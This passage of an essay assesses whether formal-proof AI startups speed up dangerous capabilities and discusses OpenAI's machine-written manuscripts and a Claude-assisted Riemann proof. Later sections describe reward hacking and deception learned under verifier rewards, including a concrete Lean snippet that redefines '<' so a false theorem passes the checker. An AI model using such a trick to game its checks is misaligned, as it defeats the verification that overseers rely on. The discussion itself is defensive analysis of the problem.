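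Achim had a better argument, that training on code improves a model's results on reasoning tests. He called this "an open secret in the industry" but gave no figures, and his claim is about code rather than formal proofs. The founders also disagreed about how far the effect would extend. Tenev thought it would extend even to history essays, and Achim answered, "We'll see."

Mehta reports that when Axiom announced its Stacks library, the company's Ashvin Swaminathan called mathematics "a transferable skill" because other agents can read the Lean code and build on it. That is a good reason to publish a library, but it isn't evidence that a model trained on algebraic geometry gets better at anything else.

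Aristotle's 96.8% on VERINA is the best result the companies can cite as evidence that skill in mathematics carries over to programs, because Harmonic first built the system for mathematics. But the programs in VERINA are short and written in Lean, so the step from mathematics is small. The score also doesn't show how much of Aristotle's performance came from mathematics rather than from any later training on programs.

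To test properly whether training on Lean proofs improves a model's other skills, researchers would train one copy of a model on Lean proofs and a second copy on the same amount of ordinary material. They would then compare the two on tasks without any Lean, such as repairing Python code or finding a contradiction in a contract. Hong cited no such comparison. General-purpose models don't provide the evidence either, because their training includes so much material that nobody outside can tell which part helped.

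Transfer to nearby tasks is likely, but transfer to law or history is mostly speculative. Transfer to nearby tasks is enough to justify part of the concern about dangerous capabilities, because attackers can use the same kind of search for failing inputs that Aristotle ran on VERINA.

### OpenAI's manuscripts and Claude's proof

A dangerous skill counts against these companies only to the extent that it would have arrived later without them. Their lead has been short. AxiomProver finished solving all twelve Putnam problems in December 2025, and an open-source system had done the same by April 2026, so Axiom's lead on that test was about four months at most. Since then, general-purpose models have produced more striking results.

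On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, all written by an unreleased model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product anyone can buy. If that figure is right, Hong's argument that formal methods save computing power matters less than it did, at least for running a model. The figure does not include the computing power used in training.

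Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts over a single sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction used in two others, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The withdrawn and revised papers make up about 2% of the total, but the share of faulty papers is probably higher because specialists can't read 722 papers in a few weeks. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings.

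OpenAI released Lean versions of many of the proofs, and Lean would reject a complete proof that depended on a wrong sign. This supports the startups' case for formal checking, but not their claim that they should be the ones to do it, because OpenAI, a general AI laboratory, did the checking as part of its own process. OpenAI says its model worked for about 88 hours on its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and that formalizing and verifying the result took another 17 hours, or about a sixth of the total time.

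One claim from OpenAI's model is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis six weeks later implies this claim, whether or not the argument in OpenAI's manuscript is sound, because under the hypothesis every zero with a positive real part has real part exactly 1/2.

Alpöge's proof is much better supported. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities express "full confidence" that it is correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, hasn't decided whether to pay. According to Business Standard, the institute's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance.

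Alpöge used an internal version of Claude. According to International Business Times, he chose the general approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The resulting library depends directly only on Mathlib, so it used no code from Harmonic, Axiom or Math Inc. Claude may have learned something from Lean files that the companies had published, but that would be a much smaller contribution than building the prover.

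In 2024 Tenev guessed that AI would solve Navier–Stokes in 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis in 2029. OpenAI has claimed a Navier–Stokes solution in 2026, as he guessed, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis three years earlier than he guessed. He was right to expect so much from AI in mathematics, but neither result came from Harmonic. Hong said that leading models "perform very poorly" at autoformalization because they have seen too little Lean code, but her assessment was out of date within about a year.

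This suggests that if Harmonic and Axiom had never existed, mathematical AI would be in roughly the same place today, perhaps a few months behind in formal proofs. It doesn't show that the startups' training method was a mistake, and the large laboratories may well train on checked proofs too.

The startups could still speed up dangerous capabilities by spreading the skill to other developers, who could, for example, train on Axiom's Stacks library if the company's terms allow it. Mehta quotes Terence Tao: "The more formalized proofs you have, the more formalized proofs you can make." A cheap method that works for a company of 20 people may also work for groups that nobody monitors.

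Safety researchers are also helping to make provers better, by offering AI developers the free toolkit from Dalrymple's former programme to train their models on. He told ARIA in 2025 that this was "a win-win", because better provers would make the tools more valuable. The objection that the startups make provers better applies to this plan too, unless the extra safety from the tools outweighs the extra capability. The startups can make the same defence of their own work on verified software.

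### Dalrymple against the verifiers

By 2026 Dalrymple was urging AI laboratories to give up reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A test checks only part of what people want, so a model can pass by doing the job or by appearing to have done it. Training reinforces whatever passes. If deception sometimes works, the model deceives more often and earns more rewards for it, which reinforces deception further.

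He thinks this is what happened to OpenAI's model o3, which he called "a pathological liar". He also thinks such habits spread from one field to another, as skill may. In a well-known experiment, a model trained on examples of insecure code praised Hitler when asked about politics. Still, his diagnosis of o3 is his impression, and he offered no experiment that separates the effect of verifier rewards from everything else in its training.

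Dalrymple wants models to judge their own attempts instead, considering test results along with everything else. Axiom holds nearly the opposite view, that model judges are "pattern matchers" that fail on genuinely new proofs. Axiom is right about mathematics, since a judge that shares the prover's blind spots will miss the same mistakes. Dalrymple is more convincing about work such as advising a patient, where no kernel can check whether an answer is good. His method could also use Lean, with the kernel's output as one of the test results the model considers.

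He makes a partial exception for proofs. He told ARIA that a kernel's feedback is much harder to "reward hack", or cheat. In 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that Lean "might actually be OK" at today's capability level when combined with SafeVerify, a tool that compares a submitted proof with the theorem the model was supposed to prove. He expects stronger systems to find ways around SafeVerify, or to prove the wrong statement in some subtle way.

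That extra tool is necessary because a sound kernel isn't enough. Suppose a training program asks for a proof that every natural number is less than 5, which is false, and lets the model add its own lines above the theorem:

```lean
instance cheat : LT Nat := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩

theorem target : ∀ n : Nat, n < 5 := fun _ => trivial   -- accepted
```

The first line changes the meaning of `<` so that any number counts as less than any other. The theorem looks the same, Lean accepts it, and a list of its axioms shows nothing suspicious. The statement is true under the new meaning, so the kernel has made no mistake. To catch the trick, the training program has to state the theorem in a clean file and check that the model proved exactly that statement.

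On the Lean users' forum, Lean Zulip (2025), Violeta Hernández recalled that when someone proposed a blockchain for verified proofs, people immediately found many ways to cheat it. She trusted Mathlib but regretted that Lean couldn't give the same assurance "in adversarial situations". Training is adversarial even if the model has no bad intentions, because training involves millions of attempts and reinforces any trick that works.

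In the same discussion, users wanted people to test a tool called Comparator before anyone needed it. Eleven months later, the communities used it on the Riemann proof to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched the one in Mathlib exactly. They also ran their checks on an inert export of the proof, so that no hidden command in the Lean files could interfere. A company could run similar checks automatically on every attempt during training.

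A rare loophole matters more as problems get harder. Suppose a model makes a million attempts and tries a trick in 1,000 of them, and the trick works half the time, producing 500 false successes. If its honest attempts also succeed half the time, false successes are only 0.1% of the attempts that training reinforces. But if honest attempts succeed once in 1,000, there are only 999 real proofs, and false successes are about a third of the reinforced attempts. The numbers are invented, but they support Dalrymple's doubt about stronger systems, which will spend more of their training on problems that are nearly impossible for them.

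With a good checker, his argument applies only weakly to the prover. It applies more strongly to the other parts of the loop, where the conjecturer earns rewards for "interesting" statements or a model decides whether a translation is faithful, because a system can still earn rewards there by looking good. Training with a perfect checker gives the model no reason to learn deception, but it doesn't teach the model to be honest with people either.

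### A pace that someone could check

The startups say little about what would make them slow down. On its mission page, Axiom explains its self-improving loop in detail but doesn't name any limit or test that a new model must pass before release. Math, Inc. promises a "predictable pace" in its vision statement but doesn't say who would measure it or what would happen if a model improved faster than predicted. Both documents are pitches, and the companies could have safety commitments elsewhere. Axiom's team includes Aram Markosyan, who led safety and fairness research at Meta's AI laboratory FAIR, according to Thought Economics.

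Tenev has promised to take safety "much more seriously" once Harmonic connects its model to the outside world, and outsiders can at least watch for that connection. But the promise depends on the model's access, not its capability, so it would not apply to a disconnected prover that became very good at finding flaws in other people's software.

Math, Inc. could easily turn its phrase into a commitment. Before each training run, the company would write down how well it expects the new model to prove theorems and find exploitable flaws in ordinary C programs. If it expected the model to find 10% of the flaws in a test set and the model found 40%, the company would find out why before training further.
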